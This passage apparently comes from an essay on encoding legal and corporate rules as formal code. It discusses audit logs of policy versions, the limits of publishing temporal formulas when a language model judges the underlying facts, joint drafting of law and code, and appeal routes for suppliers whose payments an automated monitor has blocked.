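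Kaptein and colleagues want the log to record which version of each policy was in force at every step. If a firm extends its approval window from 24 to 48 hours on 1 March, an auditor can then judge a payment from 28 February by the 24-hour rule. With fixed rules and recorded inputs, the auditor can also reproduce each decision exactly, which isn't possible with a reviewer's private judgement.

The reply is stronger for the formula than for what surrounds it. Most of the disputes in these cases were about the atomic propositions, such as what distance is safe, whether a legal ground is valid and whether an approval was considered. If a language model decides whether those propositions are true, publishing the temporal formula reveals the least controversial part of the system. Inspection also requires people who can read the notation, and the experiments on misread formulas suggest that fewer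 people can read it than think they can.

Some of the difficulty comes from formalising a text after it is finished. Witt et al. describe two strands of "rules as code", one converting existing laws into code and the other drafting the legal text and the code together. With joint drafting, the question of whether each speeding reading is a separate offence would come up while the legislature could still answer it. A company can easily do the same with its own policies, since the finance director who wrote the payment rule is usually available to clarify it. Joint drafting won't settle the meaning of words such as "effective", which lawmakers may have left open on purpose so that courts could apply them to unforeseen cases.

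The people a rule affects also need a practical way to contest it. At the conference where Shay and colleagues presented their work, the moderator, Harry Surden, drew a lesson from automatic copyright takedowns on video platforms, which often remove legitimate material. He said an appeal should be as easy as a takedown. A supplier whose payment a monitor has blocked knows the payment is late but never sees the formula that blocked it. To contest the block, the supplier would need to know which rule stopped the payment and reach someone with the authority to release it.
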